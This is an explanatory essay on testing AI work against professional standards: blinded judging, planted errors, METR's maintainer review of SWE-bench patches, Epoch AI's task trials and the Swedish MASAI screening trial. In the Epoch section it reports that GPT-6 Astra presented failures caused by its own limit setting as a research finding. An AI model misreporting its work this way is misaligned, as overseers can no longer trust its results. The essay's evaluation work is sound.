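Skill at recognizing AI writing can be a drawback in a judge of quality, because it undoes the blinding. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), experts graded anonymous answers to Indian legal exams and often commented that the style made them suspect AI. A panel judging quality therefore needs people who know the subject, whether or not they can recognize AI writing.

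### The deadline Anna did not ask about

People can't spot some flaws in a piece of work unless they already know what it should contain. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 50 tax assignments and describes a client called Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes.

US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Both of Anna's dates qualify, and an AI agent using OpenAI's Astra model correctly told her so. But the five-year window moves with the sale date. If she sells at the end of August 2027, the window starts at the end of August 2022 and includes exactly two years when she lived there. If she sells later, it includes less than two years, and she loses the exclusion.

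Home sales often fall through or run late, so Anna needs to know this. Astra left out the deadline in all five attempts, and Anthropic's Opus included it in all five. On another assignment, though, Opus 5.5 told a separating couple that they were not legally married, which it had assumed without checking.

Astra's advice contains no false statement about Anna's two dates, and a judge who checks it carefully against her question will find that it answers correctly. Only someone who knows how the exclusion expires, and thinks of it, will see that something is missing. Anna would pay an adviser because she doesn't know this herself.

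The format of the test affects how likely a judge is to notice that Astra left out the deadline. A judge who compares Astra's answer with one of Opus's will learn about the deadline from Opus's answer and can mark Astra down for omitting it. A judge who sees only Astra's answer gets no such hint, and neither does one who sees two answers that both omit the deadline, which is likely if the human adviser was also in a hurry.

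Surge AI has tax experts write a list of criteria for each assignment in advance, so that grading doesn't rely on the judge's memory. A grader who would never have thought of the deadline can still check whether an answer mentions it. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of the time. With such a strict pass mark, useful work can fail over small omissions. The list also contains only what the experts thought of, so expertise is still needed to write the criteria, if not to judge the answers.

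### Planting known errors

The most direct way to find out what judges notice is to plant errors in the work they review. The tester copies good deliverables, adds an error to each copy, and mixes the copies in with the ordinary deliverables. The share of planted errors that judges catch estimates s. The tester leaves verdicts on these copies out of the comparison between the AI and the professionals.

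Estimating s precisely takes a fair number of errors. If judges catch 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% range is 36% to 81%. The number of judgments the main test needs is proportional to 1/s², so it differs by a factor of five between the ends of that range. If judges catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%, and the factor falls to two. The tester should spread the errors across many judges, since showing all 100 to one person measures only how well that person catches errors.

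The same check has to include clean copies, because a judge who rejects everything will catch every planted error. If false alarms are rare, the tester can correct the main results for missed errors. For example, if judges find serious errors in 2% of the AI's deliverables and catch 60% of the planted ones, the true rate is about 3.3%.

The planted errors need to resemble real ones, because obvious errors, such as a bathroom with a negative floor area, make judges look better than they are. It is better to use mistakes that AI systems and professionals have made, and to estimate s separately for each kind, because a judge who catches every arithmetic slip may miss most legal ones. Planting the same errors in both AI and human work would also show whether fluent writing hides them, which the contracts study left open.

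Testers can easily plant an omission or a mistake. In Anna's case, the tester could delete the passage about August 2027 from one of Opus's answers and see how many tax advisers object. For peer review, the tester could put a statistical mistake into a sound manuscript and count how often human and AI reviewers find it.

Automated judges need the same check. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had three AI models sit a written legal exam in Poland and had GPT-4o grade their work. GPT-4o gave them 85, 88 and 90 points, all above the official committee's marks, and its comments dealt mostly with surface features. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models should do better. Researchers could measure the improvement by planting errors in the work being graded, and the check is easy to repeat whenever the judge or the AI worker changes.

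The method can't measure how well a panel detects errors that nobody has thought of. New AI systems may fail in ways that no professional would, and a panel that catches every familiar mistake could still miss those failures.

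## Software maintainers and a research institute judge work they must use

Someone who uses the work can still find an error that nobody thought to plant. Suppose an AI builds a budget spreadsheet and types one total as a number instead of writing a formula. The total is correct at delivery, so a judge who adds up the rows will find nothing wrong. A month later, an accountant adds a row and sees that the total hasn't changed.

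Most of the judges described so far never had to use what they approved. When evaluators for the Center for AI Safety decided that a client would accept a freelance project, no client then had to work with it. The maintainers of an open-source software project, by contrast, decide which outsiders' changes to accept and usually have to fix a change if it causes trouble two years later.

### Four maintainers and 296 code changes

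SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of AI coding, with 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A program grades each solution by running tests. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports how maintainers judged solutions that had passed. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and maintainers who accept it "merge" it into the main version.

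Four maintainers took part: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025, covering 95 of the 500 problems. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 appear to be failing changes that METR included to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. The tests had done so on only one of 27 problems.

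The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They knew that some of the changes came from people but not which ones. They worked in GitHub, as they normally do, and never saw two solutions to the same problem in one batch. METR acknowledges that the blinding was imperfect. A maintainer might recognize a human change already in the project, or guess from the style that AI had written another. Recognizing a merged change would probably make a maintainer more likely to approve it, which would make the AI look worse by comparison.

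The maintainers would have merged 68% of the human changes and about 40% of the AI changes that had passed the tests. The second figure follows from two gaps that METR reports. Let T be the average share of the AI's attempts that passed the tests, and M the share that maintainers would merge, counting every attempt that failed the tests as a rejection. T is 34.9 points higher than M. METR's researchers also allow for the maintainers' strictness by dividing M by 0.68, which reduces the gap to 24.2 points:

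T − M = 34.9

T − M/0.68 = 24.2

Solving these gives T as about 58% and M as about 23%, so M/T is about 40%. Even after the adjustment for strictness, about 42% of the passing changes fall short, which METR describes as roughly half.

The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human changes, although the projects had already merged all of them. Without that baseline for the 40%, a reader would blame the AI for every rejection of its work. The Remote Labor Index counts all the freelancers' deliverables as successes, but its judges would probably reject some of those too if they saw them again without the label.

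With only 47 human changes, the 95% range for their 68% rate is about 53% to 81%. If we treat all the changes as independent, the gap between human and AI work is 28 points, give or take about 15, and the human changes account for more than four-fifths of the variance in that estimate. The maintainers reviewed only half of the human changes to save time. Reviewing the other half would have improved the precision of the comparison more than doubling the number of AI changes.

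Four maintainers are also a small sample. The adjusted gap between test results and maintainers' verdicts was 43 points for pytest and 18 for scikit-learn. One person reviewed all the pytest changes, so the gap may be larger there because pytest has higher standards or because that reviewer was strict.

METR also cautions against treating the result as a contest between people and AI. The developers' changes were final versions, usually revised after reviewers' comments, while the AI had one attempt. The AI also had an advantage, because the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, though a good change normally includes them. Comparing the AI's changes with developers' first drafts would be fairer, but maintainers would learn less about how much of the AI's work is ready to merge.

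### What the automatic tests missed

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes passed the tests but didn't fix the problem or contained bugs. Others fixed the problem but broke something else. The rest worked but were badly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions.

The mix of failures shifted as the models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests and still didn't work properly. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

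Maintainers rejected some working code for its style, but fussiness over such finishing touches explains little of the gap between human and AI merge rates. The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being mergeable. They rated about 85% of the human changes at least 80% of the way there, compared with just under 60% of the AI changes that had passed the tests, by the same arithmetic as before. This gap is nearly as large as the one for merging.

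The choice of grader greatly affects how capable a model seems. Researchers at METR often describe a model by the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because the benchmark contains few very short or very long tasks.

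All five models are now old. In June 2026, the AI coding company Cognition published FrontierCode, a benchmark with criteria set by more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the benchmark's hardest subset, with 13.4%. That subset is difficult by design, so the figure isn't comparable with the 40% and doesn't show that models have got worse. It does suggest that in mid-2026 AI still could not satisfy maintainers on plenty of work.

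### A second developer takes over the code

Maintainers in the METR study applied the standards of people who have to maintain code, but nothing they approved went into use. They reviewed each change in a private copy of the project as it had been months or years earlier. Like any reviewer, they had to predict how much trouble a change would cause.

That can be hard to see from reading the code. Two programs might both add a 20% sales tax to every order, but one stores the rate in a single place and the other repeats it in thirty. Both print the same receipts and pass the same tests. When the rate changes, a developer has to make one edit in the first program but thirty in the second, and may miss one. A careful reviewer might notice the repetition, but would still have to guess how much extra work it will cause.

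*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured that kind of burden by having other developers change the code. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application. They produced 39 working solutions with AI assistants, most often GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and 37 without. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned each new developer one of these solutions to extend without AI. Seventy-five of them succeeded, 40 with code that AI had helped to write and 35 with code written by people alone. Across both phases, 95% of the 151 participants were professional developers.

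The developers in the second phase did not know whose code they had received, though some may have wondered whether AI was involved, since they had volunteered for an experiment about AI assistants. Blinding matters less here than it does when judges give opinions, because the main measure was how long the task took. Someone who dislikes AI can give its code a low mark out of prejudice, but badly organized code takes longer to change whether or not the developer realizes why.

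In the calculations on missed flaws, a test could detect a flaw only as often as judges noticed it. The main advantage of using work over inspecting it is that a flaw that slows the developer down affects the result even if nobody notices it. This happens only if the new task involves the flawed part of the code. A repeated tax rate would not slow down a developer whose task was to change the color of a button.

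The median time was 136 minutes for AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56). If we picked one developer from each group at random, the one with AI-assisted code would have been faster only about 54% of the time. The groups also did not differ significantly on CodeHealth, an automatic score that falls when code has features known to make it hard to understand.

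As with the ten-judge test at the start, the absence of a significant difference does not show that the two kinds of code are alike. The 95% range runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. An employer can take some comfort that a much larger slowdown is unlikely. But 38 minutes is 22% of the median time for code written without AI, and few employers would treat a difference that large as negligible.

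Borg and colleagues conclude that any improvement in speed or quality was "at most small and highly uncertain". For speed, "uncertain" fits the evidence better than "at most small". They also estimated the effect with a Bayesian model, which combines the data with a starting assumption. Their best estimate was that code by developers who habitually used AI took 13% less time to extend, but the range ran from 46% less to 33% more. When they started from a pessimistic assumption about AI, the probability that its use had made the code quicker to extend fell from 76% to under 40%. The result of a larger experiment would have depended less on the starting assumption.

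The researchers planned for 128 developers in the second phase but had 75. That gave them a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations and a 17% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. They would have needed about 860 developers to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in either direction with 80% power. Large samples are hard to avoid because completion times vary so much, and one developer spent 13 hours on the task. Nearly half of the participants in the whole experiment took breaks, so the researchers often had to replace the recorded time with the developer's own estimate.

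Another possible weakness is that only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. If bad code had driven developers away, the completion times would not show it. The missing solutions probably had little effect on the comparison. The researchers invited about three developers for each solution from the first phase, so the two groups started out similar in size, and they remained so at the end.

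A good inspection score can leave out something a user would care about, such as the size of a program. In the first phase, a participant who pushed the AI as far as possible added 10,788 lines of code, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. The resulting solution had the second-highest CodeHealth score of that phase. About nine-tenths of the added lines were comments, tests and a design library, so the addition was less alarming than it sounds. But Borg and colleagues point out that a program takes more effort to maintain as it grows, even if each part is easy to read.

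The experiment also tested only a single extension of code that people may keep for ten years, so it could not show what happens after fifty changes, when small problems have had time to build up. Borg and colleagues cite a less reassuring 2026 study of 806 GitHub projects. Development sped up in projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, but their code became considerably more complex and triggered more automatic warnings.

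The experiment took place in late 2024, when AI usually assisted a developer who still wrote the code. Agents now write whole changes, and the next developer will often use an agent too. The results from these 75 developers can't show whether this shift makes code easier or harder to maintain, but another experiment with the same design could test this.

### Eleven tasks from Epoch AI's own work

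Organizations can also judge AI on work they need themselves. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI agents to do parts of his job. The agents failed every task, though Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* argues for this kind of test, in which people subjectively grade AI's work on realistic tasks and repeat the exercise as AI improves.

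Epoch AI extended the idea in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Six models attempted each task once, without human help. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, along with about as much background information as a new employee would get.

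*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used a rubric for each task, listing the points on which Epoch would assess an employee's work. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely leave the task to AI. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. The summary of the test does not name the graders.

That does not mean AI could do 65% of Epoch's work. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these deliverables if an employee had submitted them. The remaining third of the work may also be the hardest. For example, models could suggest promising research topics but had trouble turning them into useful experiments. They did better on coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined, than on tasks that depended on judgment.

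In November, Hong reported results for six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Again, none met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is compatible with this, because that benchmark counts how many projects are acceptable, while an employer needs to know that the next piece of work will be acceptable too.

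Epoch's standard is strict, and we don't know how often people would meet it. Employees' first drafts often need revision. In METR's study, even finished human work passed only 68% of the time when maintainers reviewed it again. If Epoch's staff would score 90% on a first attempt, a model that scores 65% would be 25 points behind them, though it falls 35 points short of 100%.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. This makes sense for tracking what AI still can't do. But if Epoch removes each task once AI can do it, models may keep failing every remaining task even as they take over more of the work.

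Eleven tasks are too few for a precise estimate in any case. Even a model that failed all 11 might succeed on up to 24% of similar tasks. If a model's scores varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% range around its average would extend about 13 points either way. With only about two tasks per area, the test is weak evidence of how good AI is at graphic design in general, and even weaker evidence about other employers.

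### Context and blinding together

A pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models shows most clearly what Epoch gains from judging its own work. Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models could produce, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A judge who received only the write-up would have seen a surprising result supported by data, while someone who runs such experiments would want to know why so many runs were empty.

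Knowing the context also helps people judge matters of taste. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow, but it crammed too much into its chart. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. An outsider who didn't know what Epoch wanted its readers to see might have preferred the chart with more information.

Epoch's decision to automate part of its chart-making is good evidence for a similar reason. Epoch has to correct any bad charts or publish them under its own name, while a paid judge loses nothing by approving one.

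But this was not a blind comparison with human work, so the scores may partly reflect what the graders think of AI, as readers' ratings did in the story experiments. Staff who grade an AI on their own jobs also have a personal interest in the result. Some may want it to fail, while others may be inclined to see rapid AI progress because their institute studies it. A detailed rubric limits both biases, but graders still have to make subjective judgments, such as whether a chart is too cluttered.

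Judges can have the context and still be blind, as the maintainers largely were in METR's study. Epoch could give the same assignments to employees, mix their first drafts with the AI's, and have editors apply the rubric without knowing the source. The blinding would be imperfect because the editors would recognize some of their colleagues' work.

The editors could then finish each draft and record how long that took. METR suggests a similar follow-up for software, comparing the time that AI agents and people take to reach a finished change. Suppose a report takes an employee six hours. If an editor can bring an AI draft up to standard in two, the draft saves four hours even though it failed the rubric. If the editor can't trust any of it and has to check every figure before redoing the work, the report may take longer than six hours.

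In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. Even after the experiment, the developers estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster, and the researchers found the slowdown only by comparing how long the work took with and without AI. The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. AI coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown may well have disappeared.

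## Breast-cancer screening: a trial that counted missed cancers

METR had to time developers with and without AI because the developers' own impressions were wrong. Swedish researchers made a similar comparison for breast-cancer screening in the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). AI took over part of the radiologists' work for about 53,000 women, and the researchers waited two years to find out which cancers the screening had missed. This is a substitution study, in which AI takes over work that staff were doing and researchers measure the results.

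### How AI replaced most second readings

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the part of southern Sweden where the trial took place, the second radiologist sees the first one's assessment. If they suspect cancer, they recall the woman for more tests, and two radiologists discuss the difficult cases at a consensus meeting.

Radiologists are scarce, and second readings take up a lot of their time. Nearly all of the women screened have no cancer, but second readings do find some additional cancers. In the trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading, or about 23 more among 53,000 women.

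In the trial, a commercial AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score as they read. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after reading the image without them. The AI flagged about the top 1% as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

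So AI replaced the second reader for more than nine women in ten, but a radiologist still read every mammogram.

### Why comparing readings of the same images is not enough

Running the AI on mammograms that radiologists have already read and comparing the two sets of readings would be cheaper, but it would not reveal the cancers that both missed, because doctors take a biopsy only if somebody suspects cancer. In a group of 100 women with cancer, the radiologist and the AI might both spot 60 of the cancers, each spot another 10 that the other misses, and both miss the remaining 20. The researchers would learn of only 80 cancers, so each reader would seem to have found 70 out of 80, or 88%, when the true figure is 70%. The comparison would look the same if both had missed 200 cancers instead of 20.

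*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations. Having the AI read every scan first and pass only the high-risk ones to a radiologist could have reduced the radiologists' reading by about 70%, but would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. That 2.7% can't include cancers the radiologists had overlooked, because those were not found at screening.

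It is better for AI and radiologists to read new mammograms in parallel, because doctors can then follow up the AI's suspicions too. A Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD did this. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). That is good evidence about cancers that at least one reader noticed, but when every reader missed a cancer, doctors had no disagreement to investigate.

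Those cancers appear later, often when the woman notices a lump. Doctors call a cancer an interval cancer if it is diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, interval cancers make up around 30% of cancers in screened women. Some grow quickly after the screening, some don't show on a mammogram, and the radiologist missed the others. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, so they include many of the most serious failures of screening.

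Counting missed cancers can change which system looks better. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, with the newer version 2.1 on past mammograms. The new version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were nearly the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. A hospital that looked only at the cancers its radiologists had caught would have seen a clear improvement, but not that it didn't extend to the ones they had missed.

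Even with later diagnoses included, a study of past images can't show how radiologists respond to the AI. A radiologist who sees a low score may look less carefully, while one who knows nobody else will check the image may look more carefully. To measure these effects, the researchers had to give radiologists the scores during real screening.

### What happened to 105,915 women

Screening ran from April 2021 to December 2022. Of the 106,106 women who came, 172 opted out. Software randomly assigned the rest to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading, and the researchers later excluded 19. Neither the women nor the staff who took the images knew the assignment. The radiologists did, because they used the AI's scores to read the mammograms in the AI-supported group. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

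The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but that matters less here than knowing the author did in the story experiments, because the main result was whether a woman later turned out to have cancer. A radiologist's view of AI could affect that result only through how carefully they read the scans.

Because the trial involved real patients, the researchers also needed a criterion for stopping it early. They could halt it after 80,000 women if AI-supported screening was finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5, but it was finding 6.1.

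*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in The Lancet, adds the interval cancers. The last row of the table below converts the interval-cancer rates, 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000, into numbers of women.

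| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings, found 29% more cancers and recalled almost the same number of healthy women. The researchers didn't measure the time saved, but Lång and colleagues estimated it for the first 80,000 women at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 readings an hour.

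### Reading a non-inferiority result

The trial mainly aimed to show that AI-supported screening did not lead to many more interval cancers than double reading. Its public registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), sets the margin at 20%. The researchers posted the registration three days before they enrolled the first woman, so they could not have chosen the margin to suit the results.

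The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, and we need its 95% confidence interval. Statisticians work with the logarithm of a ratio, because halving and doubling are then equally far from no change. When events are rare, the standard error of the logarithm depends almost entirely on the number of events in each group:

√(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.151

The logarithm of the ratio is −0.129. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −0.426 and 0.168, which convert back to ratios of 0.65 and 1.18. Gommers and colleagues report the same range.

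A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the non-inferiority margin is 1.20. The whole range lies below 1.20, so the result rules out an increase of 20% or more, and AI-supported screening is non-inferior. But the range includes 1, so the result doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. The reported p-value of 0.41 is for the comparison with 1, not the test of non-inferiority.

The trial would have been inconclusive if the range had been 0.90 to 1.30. With a range of 1.05 to 1.15, AI would have passed despite clearly increasing interval cancers, because the increase would have been smaller than the margin.

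The trial met its target narrowly. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the upper end of the 95% range would have been 1.21, and the trial would have missed the target. Using a 95% range is stricter than accepting the 5% risk of error in the earlier sample-size calculations, because only 2.5% of the probability lies above the range. At a 5% risk, the upper end for the observed result would be 1.13.

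In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the 12% fall a clinically relevant improvement. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, supports AI-assisted reading but notes that the fall was not statistically significant. The panel's description is safer, since the data are compatible with a 35% fall or an 18% rise.

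### How much harm the margin allows

Twenty percent more interval cancers would be about 35 extra cases per 100,000 women screened. The researchers accepted that possibility in return for the lighter workload. Someone who valued radiologists' time less could reasonably have chosen a smaller margin.

The margin is also looser than it sounds, because many interval cancers are not mistakes. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They found visible signs of cancer in only 31.1%. If that share applied in Sweden, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers after double reading were visible ones that radiologists had missed. A 20% rise in interval cancers would be 19 more cases. If these were all visible cancers,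 the number of such misses would have risen by

19/29 = 66%

Cancers that no reader could have seen dilute the difference between the groups, just as missed flaws dilute a difference in win rates. The calculation may underestimate AI, which might detect signs that radiologists can't see even in retrospect.

### Why the trial needed so many women

Precision depends on the number of interval cancers, and fewer than two women in 1,000 develop one, so a precise trial needs a great many women. The table shows the 95% range if both groups have the same number of interval cancers, at the rate seen with double reading.

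| Women per group | Interval cancers per group | 95% range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18 | 0.52–1.92 |
| 53,000 | 93 | 0.75–1.33 |
| 131,000 | 231 | 0.83–1.20 |
| 268,000 | 472 | 0.88–1.14 |

With 10,000 women per group, the researchers could not have ruled out a near doubling of interval cancers. Even at MASAI's actual size, equal numbers of interval cancers in the two groups would not have been enough to show non-inferiority. If AI-supported screening were exactly as good as double reading, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of showing non-inferiority. Raising that chance to 80% would have required about 268,000 women per group.

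Lång and colleagues expected 100,000 women in total to give at least 80% power, but they don't state the interval-cancer rate or the true effect of AI they assumed. At the rates the trial found, it would have had 80% power only if AI really reduced interval cancers by about 23%. The low power doesn't invalidate the pass, but a failure would have been weak evidence about the AI.

CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a trial launched in November will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. If half of them get AI-supported screening and interval cancers are as common as in Sweden, the trial would be large enough for a 20% margin.

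Enrolling more women can't shorten the wait, though. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, so the two-year follow-up ended in December 2024, and the researchers allowed another six months for the cancer registry to be updated. The final results appeared in January 2026, almost five years after the first screening.

### The 65 extra cancers

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Counting both kinds, the AI group had 420 cancers and the other group had 355. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, and chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time.

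Double reading would probably have found some of the 65 extra cancers at a later screening, so AI gave these women an earlier diagnosis. Others may be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have made the woman ill and that she is treated for needlessly. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, points out that neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer were endpoints of the trial, so the effect of AI-supported screening on both is unknown.

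Hernström and colleagues address overdiagnosis by examining the types of cancer found. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. The lowest-grade in situ cancers, the most likely to be harmless, were no more common with AI. That is reassuring, but the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive grade, with 100 cases with AI and 67 without. Lång and colleagues suggest that a more sensitive method may find a backlog of cancers the first time it is used. If so, the excess should shrink in later rounds of screening.

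This also affects how to read the trial's figures for sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without (262 of 355). If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. So about two thirds of the gain comes from finding more cancers at screening, and any overdiagnosed cancers among them would raise sensitivity without helping anybody.

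The interval cancers give some evidence of a benefit from AI. In the AI group, 38 were larger than 20 millimetres, compared with 48 in the double-reading group, and 43 were of subtypes with a poorer outlook, compared with 59. However, each difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### Other hospitals, newer software and no radiologist

All the readings took place at one unit in Malmö, with one make of mammography machine and one AI system. Most of the 16 radiologists were experienced, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. The programme recalls few women by international standards, and the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. Lång and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's performance will vary with the equipment, but expect differences between radiologists to matter more. That is a reason to test the system again with less experienced readers,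 even at a hospital with the same machines.

Detection can also improve overall while getting worse for one kind of cancer. Invasive lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram. Radiologists with AI found 31 of these cancers, while double reading found 40. The difference may be due to chance, but the trial is too small to rule out a real disadvantage.

The result also does not cover AI reading alone. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists in the AI group found only six cancers in 30,464 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7. Those six are only the cancers that a radiologist noticed, so they do not show that a hospital could safely leave such images unread, which the trial never tested. Radiologists recalled just 38.9% of the women whom the AI flagged as extra high risk. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 recalled. Euronews' *AI may help detect aggressive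 breast cancers earlier, researchers say* (2026) reports that parts of Sweden and Denmark are already introducing AI-assisted screening, but that researchers say it is not ready to replace human oversight.

Radiologists' skills may change as well. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could rely on AI too much once they believe it is safe. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. A before-and-after study can't rule out other causes for the drop. In MASAI, the increase in cancers found was 20% in the first report and 29% in the full results. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have been learning to use the AI better, but the difference could also be due to chance.

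New versions of the software come out faster than trials can test them. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the MASAI mammograms so that researchers can run new versions on them and compare the scores with what happened to each woman. This would quickly expose a version that gave low scores to known cancers, but it would not show how radiologists would read the images when given the new scores. Hospitals would therefore still have to monitor interval cancers after each update.

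## Driverless taxis: how much work it takes to bound rare serious errors

The Swedish screening trial needed more than 100,000 women because fewer than two in 1,000 developed an interval cancer. Many serious errors at work are even rarer. A good payroll clerk may go years without paying a salary to the wrong person, and an employer who hands the job to an AI will want to know that it makes this mistake as rarely. Some of the best evidence on errors this rare comes from driverless taxis, which have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads. US regulators require the taxis' operators to report even minor crashes.

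### What a clean run rules out

Suppose an AI makes a serious error in a share p of its tasks, and a tester checks n tasks picked at random. The chance that none of them contains a serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5% for some value of p, a clean run rules that value out at 95% confidence. The boundary is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

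p ≈ 3/n

If an AI completes n tasks without a serious error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Completing 220 tasks, the number OpenAI had graded for GDPval, without a serious error would rule out only rates above about 1.4%. An AI that made a dangerous mistake in one task out of 100 would still get through 220 tasks without one about 11% of the time.

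The hours in this table assume 109 minutes of expert review per task, as in GDPval.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean tasks needed | Hours of expert grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 545 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,450 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 54,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 545,000 |

One expert would need about 27 years to do 54,500 hours of grading. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the AI makes no serious errors during the test. If the tester finds one, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and if the tester finds two, it becomes 6.3. An AI that makes one serious error in 20,000 tasks has half the error rate allowed by a limit of one in 10,000, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a serious error. To raise its chance of passing to 80%, the tester would need about 194,000 tasks and would have to allow up to 12 serious errors.

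The graders also have to notice the errors. If they catch 60% of them, finding none in n tasks shows only that the error rate is below 3/(0.6n), so the number of tasks needed rises from 30,000 to 50,000.

### Comparing two rare rates

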